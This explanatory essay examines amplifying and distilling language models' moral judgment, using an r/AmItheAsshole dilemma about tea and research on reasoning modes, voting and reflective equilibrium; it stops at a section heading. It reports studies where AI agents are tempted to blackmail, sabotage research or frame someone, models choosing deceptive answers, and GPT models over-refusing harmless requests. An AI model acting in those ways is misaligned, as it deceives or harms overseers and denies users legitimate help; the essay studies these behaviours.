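# Amplifying a Language Model's Moral Judgment before Distilling It

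## Spending more computation on a value question and training on the result

Developers can often get a better answer from a language model by spending more computation on the question. The model can reason at length before it answers, consult a document of principles, answer the same question many times and keep the most frequent reply, or exchange drafts with other models. Procedures like these are called amplification. They are slow and cost money every time someone asks a question, so developers often follow them with distillation, which trains a model to give the amplified answer directly. Iterated amplification repeats both steps, starting each round with the model trained in the previous one.

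When a model spends extra computation on a sum or a computer program, a developer can check the answer before training on it. It is much less clear what would count as checking an answer about what somebody ought to do. Training on amplified moral answers may produce a model that judges better, or one that only repeats its old judgments more consistently.

### One dilemma from start to finish

In early 2025 a man described a quarrel about tea on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Caffeine gives his girlfriend of three years debilitating anxiety. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it. She felt judged, and feared that she could not talk to him about it if she did become anxious later. He wanted to know whether he was wrong to question her. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four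 models 2,939 posts from the forum, including this one, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. Three models answered that no one was at fault in the quarrel, and the fourth answered that the girlfriend was.

Suppose a developer uses one of the three as the generator, the model whose answers are the starting point. Its ordinary, short answer is that he was worried, she is free to choose, and no one is at fault.

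That answer is partly a matter of chance. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score $z_i$ for every token it could write next, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A token that is twice as likely as another at temperature $T = 1$ is four times as likely at $T = 0.5$, and near $T = 0$ the model almost always picks the most likely token. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) found that changing the temperature alone could move the rate at which a model broke a rule by up to 48 percentage points.

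The developer then amplifies the judgment by having the generator first write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while thinking, before its final answer. The generator's context includes a page of principles, one of which is about respecting adults' choices. The trace contains a point the short answer left out. Asking once was considerate, but he kept pushing after she had made her choice, and as a result she no longer felt able to come to him. The amplified verdict is that he was slightly at fault and should tell her she can still talk to him.

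To make a training example, the developer pairs the original post with the amplified answer and leaves out the page of principles. The developer may also remove the trace or keep it, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the amplified answer more probable given the post. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. The trained model is called the student. It may be the generator itself or a different, often smaller model.

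Some weeks later, a woman asks the student about her diabetic father, who was lectured for wanting a second slice of his birthday cake. Without being shown any principles, the student immediately replies that one reminder was fair but the lecture was not. The generator needed a long trace and a document to make this kind of judgment. From a single training example, though, the student could have learned something about respecting a choice once the person has made it, or only that people who fuss over food and drink are to blame. Finding out which requires testing it on new dilemmas.

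Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a very similar process. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated requests for advice in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted a reply under added instructions, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles and rewrote the reply to fit them better. The researchers trained a student model on the rewritten replies with SFT and tested it on fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The student misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting step. Claude Sonnet 4 was both generator and student, so the improvement did not come from a stronger model. However, these tests measure only serious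 misconduct, so a model that does well on them may still give poor advice on questions like the one about the tea.

### Four standards for a better answer

Amplification is comparatively safe in mathematics because a program can check a proof line by line and exams come with answer keys. The developer can therefore discard wrong answers before training and reward right ones automatically. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) points out that moral justifications have no such rule-based checker. To say that the amplified verdict on the tea is better than the short one, a developer has to pick a standard, and there are four main candidates.

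**Agreement with a written specification** is the easiest standard to apply, because a grader can check an answer against the relevant passage. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, describes the values and behavior the company intends for its models and has a direct role in training them. Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may fall short of the document. Graders can use this standard to measure that shortfall, but not to judge whether the document is right.

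No document settles every case, either. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that prescriptions for AI agents will always be incomplete and ambiguous, so applying them already requires moral competence. His group also asked models for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules in cases where helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused almost as often as in control cases where refusal was justified. Lazar attributes this to OpenAI's specification. If he is right, those refusals followed the specification but showed poor judgment.

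Researchers usually measure **agreement with human judgments**. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models, and 52 of them compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd-workers or experts. But predicting what people will say is a different skill from judging well. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw an analogy with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, including the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

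People also disagree, and combining their answers can produce a contradiction even when each person is consistent. Suppose three annotators judge the man with the tea. Anna thinks he was pushy and that this sort of pushiness is a fault, so she blames him. Ben agrees that he was pushy but thinks it is no fault between partners. Carla thinks it would be a fault but that he was not pushy. Two of the three think he was pushy, and two think such pushiness is a fault, yet two think he is not at fault. A developer who trains on the group's verdict would teach the model that he is not at fault, while one who trains on the group's reasons would teach it that he is.

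Experts can grade the **quality of the reasoning** behind a verdict. Kilov and colleagues split moral reasoning into five parts that a judge can assess separately: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, combining the reasons into a judgment, and noticing what information is missing. The amplified answer about the tea would probably score higher on at least the first part, since it included the girlfriend's fear of not being able to talk to him.

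The scores depend heavily on how the experts write their criteria. Strong models originally got middling scores on MoReBench, a large set of dilemmas with criteria written by professional philosophers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used models to rewrite the 44% of criteria that broke the benchmark's own rule against favoring one line of argument. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 on the same answers. That increase is larger than the original gap of under 12 points between the best and worst models. I would not put much weight on an absolute score on this kind of scale, although comparing two models on the same criteria is still informative.

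A model's written reasoning may also be good yet have little to do with its decision. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models used the language of mature moral reasoning almost regardless of their size or the prompt, and that in some of them the stated reasons did not match the chosen actions. Snoswell and colleagues found no paper among their 69 that checked whether a model's verdict was actually based on its justification.

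**Moral truth, if there is any,** would be the standard that the other three only approximate. But except in extreme cases, nobody can supply the correct answers, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Lazar also raises the political worry that a very powerful AI system built around one demanding conception of moral truth should frighten everyone who does not share it.

He and his co-authors would rather ask whether a model is reasonable. To them, a reasonable agent keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, backs them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. This seems a sensible standard for an adviser, but it is less useful for telling whether amplification worked, because both verdicts on the tea fall within the acceptable range. We could use it to reject an amplified answer that was badly wrong, but not to rank these two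 on their verdicts alone.

### Consistency and validity

A model is consistent if it gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or reorders its options. Its verdict is valid if the chosen standard supports it. Consistency is tempting to optimize because a developer can measure it without choosing a standard.

A toy case shows how the two can differ. Suppose the standard gives a right answer to each of two yes-or-no questions. The generator gives the right verdict in 80% of samples on the first question and 30% on the second. The developer draws many samples, takes the majority verdict on each question and trains a student to give that verdict every time.

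| | Generator gives the right verdict | Two generator samples agree | Student gives the right verdict | Two student samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 80% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Second question | 30% | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 55% | 63% | 50% | 100% |

The student is perfectly consistent but slightly less accurate than the model it came from. Voting pushed the answer to each question toward the side the generator already favored, which improves accuracy when that side is correct (the condition behind the jury theorem) and reduces it otherwise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a model on its own rankings of moral arguments. Reordering the options changed the model's verdict less than half as often as before, but its accuracy at picking the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

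Consistency still has value. Libert and colleagues treat stable verdicts as a minimum requirement for alignment, because a system whose behavior can flip with the wording of a case is not reliably following any standard, good or bad. In the tea dilemma, for example, three of the four models switched to blaming the man when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong.

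### Three kinds of gain

If a student scores better than its generator, the improvement can be of three kinds, some much more valuable than others.

The most modest gain is *less random error*. The generator is more likely to reach the right verdict but sometimes reaches the wrong one, and voting or training removes these errors. The possible gain depends on how often a model's verdicts differ across samples, and for many models they rarely do. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times out of three on 96.1% of dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar range when identical prompts were repeated days or weeks apart, with 97.5% and 98.8% agreement for two Claude models and 85.6% for a third model. By contrast, retelling the dilemmas in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and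 resampling the original wording does not reduce this sensitivity to phrasing.

The next is *better use of what the model already knows*. Here the generator knows a relevant consideration but leaves it out of its ordinary answer. Zhu and Lazar have the most direct evidence. They asked three leading models to write grading criteria for 100 dilemmas, as philosophers had done, and the models' lists captured 84% to 89% of what was in the philosophers' criteria. The same models' open-ended answers to those dilemmas scored only 68% to 72%. The gap was wider for four small models, whose lists captured 81% to 86% and whose answers scored 53% to 58%. Some of this gap comes from the format, because good advice has to omit considerations that a list can include. Listing a consideration is also easier than giving it the right weight. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that models know relevant considerations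 that amplification could add to their answers.

The most ambitious kind of improvement is *judgment the generator did not have*. The student would have to get cases right that the generator gets wrong no matter how often anyone samples it or how well they prompt it. The new judgment would have to come from a specification that people wrote, another model with different blind spots, or a chain of reasoning that reaches a conclusion no short answer would have reached. This kind of improvement is also the hardest to demonstrate, because a skeptic can always reply that a better prompt would have drawn the same judgment from the generator. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 could already write the better replies when given the principles, so most of the student's improvement looks like better use of existing knowledge, with some content added by the people who wrote the principles.

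## Why the amplified answer might be better than the model's own

There are four main reasons to expect that extra computation might improve an answer, though it does not do so by itself. Three come from work on algorithms, puzzles and chess, where a right answer or a winning move exists, and one comes from moral philosophy.

### Splitting a question into parts

A person who cannot answer a hard question alone may manage it with assistants. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method, iterated amplification. A human, $H$, works with several copies of a model, $X$, and the team goes by the name $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. The loop runs as follows:

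1. $H$ takes a question and asks $X$ a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. $X$ answers. After a fixed number of subquestions, $H$ combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
3. A second model learns to imitate $H$'s part of the work, so that the human does not have to be there for every example.
4. The second model and $X$ answer many more questions together. $X$ then trains on the questions and final answers, without the subquestions.
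5. The improved $X$ goes back to step 1 as a better assistant.

At first $X$ answers at random, and $H$ gets only the easy questions right. Once $X$ has learned to answer those, $H$ can rely on it for the easy parts of slightly harder questions, and so on.

One of the five test tasks used a fixed rule, $\sigma$, for shuffling up to 64 items. Suppose the question is where item 5 ends up after 16 shuffles. $H$ asks where it ends up after 8, gets the answer "place 40", and then asks where 8 more shuffles take the item in place 40. In symbols, $\sigma^{16}(5) = \sigma^8(\sigma^8(5))$. A model that can handle 8 shuffles can therefore help to produce training data for 16. On all five tasks, $X$ learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, although the only correct answers it had were simple lookups, such as where a single shuffle takes an item. However, a short program played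 the part of the human, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions like this.

Some moral questions can be split into smaller ones. The tea quarrel from the previous section divides quite naturally into whether the girlfriend had already decided, whether he kept pushing after that, how bad her anxiety is, and what harm his pushing did her. A model that answers these one at a time will probably miss less than one that gives a verdict straight away. Zhu and Lazar found that models can list many considerations their answers leave out, which also suggests that splitting the question would help.

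But somebody still has to decide whether the harm to her trust outweighs his reasons for worrying. Christiano and colleagues meet the same problem in their own example, a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Assistants can estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each design, but combining the estimates takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that $X$ will learn these judgments from the way $H$ combines the parts. This reliance on a human also distinguishes their method, iterated amplification, from AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by training on the results of its own search. The rules of chess determine who won, whereas iterated amplification has no outside objective, and its goal is whatever guides the human in combining the parts. If a developer has the generator combine the parts instead, the student learns the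 generator's own way of weighing things, plus whatever a page of principles adds.

Splitting the question can also change the verdict without making it better. If three samples from a model gave the same answers as Anna, Ben and Carla, voting on each part would give the verdict that the man is to blame, but voting on the whole question would give the opposite verdict. The procedure provides no way to tell which is right.

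The parts may also depend on one another. Pressing her would be no fault if she had asked him last month to talk her out of caffeine, and a copy of the model that sees only its own subquestion might never find that out. Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer. They argue that the trained model is free to judge the case as a whole, and that the amplified answer is useful for training as long as the parts help at all, even if the split is poor. A single round probably helps that much with everyday dilemmas, but many rounds are riskier. If a verdict needs two subanswers and each is right 90% of the time, both are right only about 81% of the time, and the shuffling task had exact lookups to keep such errors down.

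### Checking an answer instead of writing one

It is easier to check a completed sudoku than to complete one. If the same holds for other questions, a model can write many answers, keep the ones it judges good and train on those. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain this way. They call the quantity the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

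Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers and $g$ is the model that checks them, which may be the same model. $J(f)$ is the average quality of $f$'s answers. The checker gives each answer a score $\hat{u}_g$, the function $w$ turns scores into weights, and $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ stands for $f$'s answers after this reweighting. In the simplest version, the checker keeps some answers and discards the rest. Suppose $f$ writes 100 answers and 60 are right. If the checker keeps 50 and 40 of those are right, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, a gap of 20 points. If only 30 of the 50 are right, the gap is zero, the same as picking answers at random would give on average.

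A student that copies the kept answers closely will improve by about the size of the gap, so a developer can measure the possible improvement before training.

Amplification gains little or nothing in several situations. If every sample gives the same answer, the checker has nothing to choose between. The gain is also close to zero when checking takes the same knowledge as answering. On trivia questions, models from the Qwen-2 family answered up to 41% correctly, but choosing among their own answers raised that by less than one percentage point. A model may also be too weak to check answers. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from about 9% to 26% but did not help the smaller ones.

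A gap also shrinks with use. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers became less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognize correct answers that they rarely gave. On a value question, a model could lose an unpopular but correct verdict in this way.

The size of the gap for moral answers may depend on the standard used to judge them, since $J$ is an average of quality. A bare verdict looks more like trivia than like sudoku. To check "no one is at fault", a model has to judge the quarrel again, with the same sense of what counts as a fault. A model's verdicts also seldom differ between samples, so there is often little to choose from. A full reply has more that can be checked. A model could detect that the reply never mentions the girlfriend's fear of coming to him, or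 that it conflicts with a written principle. So the gap is probably near zero for verdicts and larger for completeness and for agreement with a specification.

Some of the best evidence on judging without an answer key comes from research planning. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Ten researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance.

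There is only weak evidence that longer thought improves such judgments. Fable 5 improved with more thinking, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. But no other model improved with effort in both versions of the test, and random guessing would score 60% or more on 92 pairs about one time in forty. The models also had biases that a developer would not want in a judge. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

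Extra effort could resolve some of the researchers' own disagreements. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading would fix both problems. But 21% of the disagreements came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is much closer to a moral disagreement and cannot be settled by rereading.

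A developer who filtered training data with judges like these would be picking almost at random. Models may do better on moral dilemmas, since the internet has far more advice about relationships than about research proposals. Still, AI agents have done well on goals that can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy, and the agents' best methods reduced them significantly.

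### Learning from judges who make different mistakes

A model can outperform everyone it learns from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on records of online chess games, leaving out players rated above a set limit. Two of the models, one trained only on players rated up to 1000 and the other only on players rated up to 1300, played at a level of about 1500.

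They could do this because imitation contains a hidden vote. A model that learns from $k$ players ends up with the average of their habits:

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$. If the model draws its moves from this average, it plays like a randomly chosen player, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it cannot do better than the best player. At a temperature near zero, it instead plays the move the players make most often. Weak players tend to blunder in different ways, so the most common move is seldom a blunder.

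Taking the most common verdict helps only if the judges' mistakes differ. Suppose three advisers face equal numbers of dilemmas about money, family and work. One is always wrong about money, one about family and one about work, so each is right two-thirds of the time. Two of the three are right on every dilemma, so a student that gives the most common verdict is always right. If all three are instead wrong about family, the student gets every family dilemma wrong too, and is right two-thirds of the time, the same as each adviser.

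The chess experiment ran into the same limit. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that more than random slips separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. As judges get better, a vote can remove fewer of their remaining mistakes.

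This is discouraging for moral questions, because if a model's verdicts seldom vary, most of its errors are systematic. Different models might make more varied mistakes, but they have learned from much of the same text. People share moral errors too. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, a student trained on its members' verdicts would have accepted it.

Zhang and colleagues claim only that their method removes noise, and they present no evidence that it leads to solutions a human expert could not have found. Reducing random error is the most modest kind of gain. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it skill denoising in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and add two other ways a model can surpass its sources: skill selection and skill generalization. In their experiments with simulated experts, diversity in the training data again helped.

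### Bringing principles and verdicts into agreement

People often improve their moral views by noticing that two of them conflict. John Rawls described this as a method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium. You start from judgments about particular cases that you made calmly and with nothing to gain, and look for general principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise whichever you are less sure of, and continue until the principles and judgments agree.

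The principle that nobody should press an adult who has already made a choice counts against the man with the tea, so a model that cleared him has to give up either the verdict or the principle. But if a friend has had four beers and decides to drive home, almost everyone thinks it right to press him hard, so the principle needs an exception for choices that endanger other people. The narrower principle still counts against the man with the tea, since the tea puts nobody else in danger. A model could work through hundreds of cases like this, and the developer could train on the verdicts it still holds afterwards.

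A coherent view can still be wrong. An aristocrat might believe that birth determines what people deserve and, whenever he feels sorry for a clever servant, treat the feeling as a mistake and correct it. His views would end up consistent, but worse than the inconsistent ones he started with. The philosopher Richard Brandt argued that if our starting judgments have no credibility of their own, making them fit together only rearranges our prejudices.

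Norman Daniels replied in "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics" (1979) that principles must also fit background theories, such as theories about what a person is and what role morality plays in society. Those theories need some support from judgments other than the ones in dispute. The aristocrat then has to reconcile his view with what he knows about how talent and character are spread among people. He may manage to, because this wider equilibrium does not guarantee truth, but he will find it harder to keep a mistaken view.

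Daniels's reply is weaker for a language model that reflects alone. The model's principles, verdicts and background theories all come from the same training, so they may share the same mistakes. It is also unclear which verdicts the model should start from, because a change of wording can easily flip them. Reflection is more promising when the model can check its views against something outside itself, such as a specification, facts about the case or the judgments of people who disagree.

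### Telling good philosophy from bad

All four arguments assume that someone can recognize better moral reasoning, whether in combining parts, keeping answers, choosing judges or revising beliefs. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that anyone knows how to do this in general. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he reports that he has made little headway in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He adds that almost nobody else is working on it, even though future AI systems may need to be good at philosophy.

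Dai's argument is partly about method. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) quotes a passage in which he says that we understand fairly well how science makes progress but understand philosophy much less, and that people seem to go about the two differently. It would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. One reader of the 2026 essay adds that people can easily get stuck on a wrong answer in philosophy, because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and observations rarely expose the mistake.

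The essay also presents the opposite view, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. He holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from each other, and that it advances through many small contributions. If so, AI systems that can do science should also be able to do philosophy, perhaps with many copies working on separate subproblems. The essay's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but without much confidence. One person who replied to Dai suggested a bleaker possibility, that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai agrees that this could be true.

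Dai's doubt seems strongest for questions on which human judgment fails, and weaker for everyday dilemmas. People can often tell a thoughtful answer from a careless one without a theory of the difference, much as mathematicians recognized good proofs long before anyone formalized logic. A developer can rely on this ability to get better advice about tea from a model, but much less to get it to settle how much the welfare of future generations counts.

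### What an experiment should find

The four arguments lead to different predictions. Testing them requires an outside standard, because a model that grades itself may only be rewarding its own habits. The tests also need to account for the format of answers. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, two student models scored higher than the filtered answers they had trained on, but only because they had learned to write their answers in the required form.

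| Source of the gain | What an experiment should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | Gains are largest on dilemmas with many separate considerations, and the student keeps them on new dilemmas | Answers mention more considerations, but experts do not prefer them |
| Checking answers | Even before training, the answers a model keeps are better than the ones it rejects, and the difference fades after a few rounds | Kept and rejected answers are equally good |
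| Many different judges | The student beats its best judge at low temperature, but only where the judges' mistakes differ | The judges' mistakes differ, yet the student never beats the best of them |
| Reflection | Models that start from different verdicts move closer together, and their revised principles work on new cases | Each model becomes more consistent but stays where it started |

Part of Dai's doubt can be tested too. Philosophers could judge which of two amplified arguments on a hard question is better, without knowing where the arguments came from. If nobody can recognize good philosophical reasoning, they should agree little more often than chance, and discussion should not help much. In the *TASTE* study, researchers agreed 53% of the time at first, and 68% of the time on judgments in which they were strongly confident after discussion. A similar rise among philosophers would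 suggest that people can recognize some good reasoning before anyone can define it, although the philosophers might also have persuaded each other of the same mistake.

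## Longer reasoning by a single model

The simplest way to amplify a judgment is to let one model write for longer before it answers. Many current models have a thinking or reasoning mode for this. When it is switched on, the model writes a reasoning trace before it replies.

For the tea quarrel, the trace might first list considerations, such as the man's good intentions and his girlfriend's right to choose, and then apply moral theories. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall, would ask which response leaves the couple happier. A deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rights, would ask whether the man respected her decision. The model then weighs these points and gives a verdict.

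Models rarely stay with one moral theory as they reason through a case. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason in four steps: name the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the case from several perspectives, and combine the results. A scoring model then divided 100 points among five moral theories for each step. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time, and only 16% to 18% of reasoning traces kept the same one throughout. Many of these changes may be small, because the points over a whole trace were spread almost evenly across the five theories. It is also unclear whether the changes make sense, because the scoring model rated few of them as justified, while human annotators accepted 94% of those they checked.

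### Reasons that produce a verdict and reasons that defend one

A trace can affect the verdict because the model has the trace in its context when it draws the verdict. For a question $q$, the probability of verdict $v$ is

$$P(v \mid q) = \sum_t P(t \mid q)\, P(v \mid q, t)$$

where $t$ runs over all the traces the model could write. If $P(v \mid q, t)$ is nearly the same for every likely trace, the reasoning only defends a verdict the model would have given anyway. If it varies a lot, the reasoning helps to produce the verdict. When a model gives its verdict first and explains it afterwards, the explanation comes too late to change anything.

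*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning before a decision with reasoning after it, using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two groups to save. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first, in dilemmas where the groups differed in size. Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that decides first relies on learned associations, such as the high status of doctors, and so may save one doctor over five criminals. The reasons models gave before deciding also matched their decisions more closely than the reasons they gave afterwards.

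The models that reasoned first saved more people, yet gave more rule-based reasons. This may be because the rule "every life counts equally", which the study classes as deontological, also favors saving the larger group.

The order of explanation and verdict matters for everyday quarrels too. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models to explain before giving a verdict, 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. When the prompt stayed the same, a model's verdict varied on only about 8% of posts, although the sample for the 22.8% figure contained a larger share of ambiguous posts. Explaining first also slightly reduced the share of verdicts that put all the blame on one side, from 71% to 67%. These posts have no established correct verdicts, so the changes may or may not be improvements.

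*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) ran a more direct test, replacing three models' own traces with traces written by human experts for 30 dilemmas. The models switched actions 81% to 92% of the time when the expert argued for the action they had rejected, and only 1% to 10% of the time when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen. So the content of a trace can determine the verdict. But the experts were arguing for a conclusion fixed in advance, and a model's own trace is often much less one-sided.

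Evidence about models' own reasoning traces is more mixed. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between an honest and a deceptive option, where being honest meant giving something up. In one case, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise. Models favored honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and they generally became more honest the longer they reasoned.

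The arguments in the traces did not seem to explain this fully. Another model tried to predict Gemma 3 27B's choices from traces cut off just before the decision. It was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest, but only 53% when it was deceptive. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose that deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the question, sampling again or adding random noise inside the model all flipped deceptive answers more often than honest ones, so writing a long trace may likewise return the model to its usual answer.

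The 53% is more informative than it sounds, because the reader almost never called an honest trace deceptive, whereas random guessing would have mislabeled about half of them. But if Yuan and colleagues are even partly right, longer reasoning sometimes works like a majority vote and strengthens whatever answer the model already tends to give, right or wrong.

### The same model with thinking on and off

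The cleanest comparison changes only whether a model's thinking mode is on. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five leading models 100 moral scenarios, three times with thinking off and three times with it on at a light setting. The reply format put the verdict before the reasons, so with thinking off the models could only explain a verdict they had already written.

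Madur measured how far the five models agreed with each other using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were assigned to the scenarios at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with thinking on.

With thinking off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios. The other 21 included selling body parts, desecrating a flag and pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five people. Alpha was only 0.08 on these 21. With thinking on, it rose to 0.23, and the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur considers this result tentative because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

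Another reason for caution is that Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, and some of that disagreement was probably due to chance. Asking the models again without any thinking would probably have reduced it too. On the 79 scenarios where the models had all agreed, asking again could only reduce agreement, and thinking broke it in four cases.

| Model | Average thinking, in tokens | Scenarios where the verdict changed | Scenarios where the named theory changed |
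|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, thinking changed the moral theory the model named as the basis for its verdict more often than it changed the verdict. However, repeating a question in the same mode also changed the named theory on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and the verdict on up to 7, so chance may account for many of the changes in both columns. The models also differed widely in how much they thought. Claude wrote 33 tokens, a sentence or two, which hardly counts as longer reasoning. More thinking might change more verdicts, although Gemini wrote 16 times as much as Claude and changed just as few verdicts.

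Thinking did make three of the five models more consistent when Madur varied who was involved in a dilemma. DeepSeek, for example, gave inconsistent verdicts on three of ten dilemmas without thinking and on one with it. But greater consistency is not always an improvement. In a dilemma about stealing from a supermarket, DeepSeek without thinking excused an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and condemned a middle-class professional who simply did not pay. Most people would draw the same distinction, but it counts as inconsistent on this measure.

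### Do reasoning models count lives more?

Developers train a reasoning model to write a trace before answering. In 2025, *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* reported that such models tended to choose by consequences or by rules, sometimes at the expense of autonomy and privacy, while models without reasoning stayed closer to human intuitions. The same year, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not reason first, on the trolley problem and the footbridge dilemma. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger into the trolley's path.

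Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and several wordings. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. When Himmelreich described the case, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o answered yes 99% to 100% of the time, much like the reasoning models. The difference reported in the earlier study therefore came from GPT-4o's reluctance to give advice, not from a different moral judgment.

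Part of the gap on the footbridge case remained. When the prompt described the case, the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 approved of pushing the stranger 71% and 43% of the time, while the two models without reasoning never did. But this result also depends on how the question is worded. When Himmelreich asked whether pushing was permissible instead, o3's approval fell to 9%, and that of GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason first, rose to 92%. GPT-4o-mini's answers may mean little, since on the trolley problem it kept answering yes even after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of yes and no.

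Samway and colleagues also found that reasoning models tend to favor saving more people. In each of six pairs, the reasoning model saved the larger group more often than its closest ordinary counterpart. The gap was widest for a small Llama model, which scored 0.58, against 0.87 for its reasoning version. The ordinary models had also reasoned step by step before deciding, so the difference probably comes more from how developers train reasoning models than from the chance to think. This fits Madur's results, in which changing only the reasoning switch raised the share of answers that a model labeled utilitarian by at most five percentage points.

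### Grading the reasons

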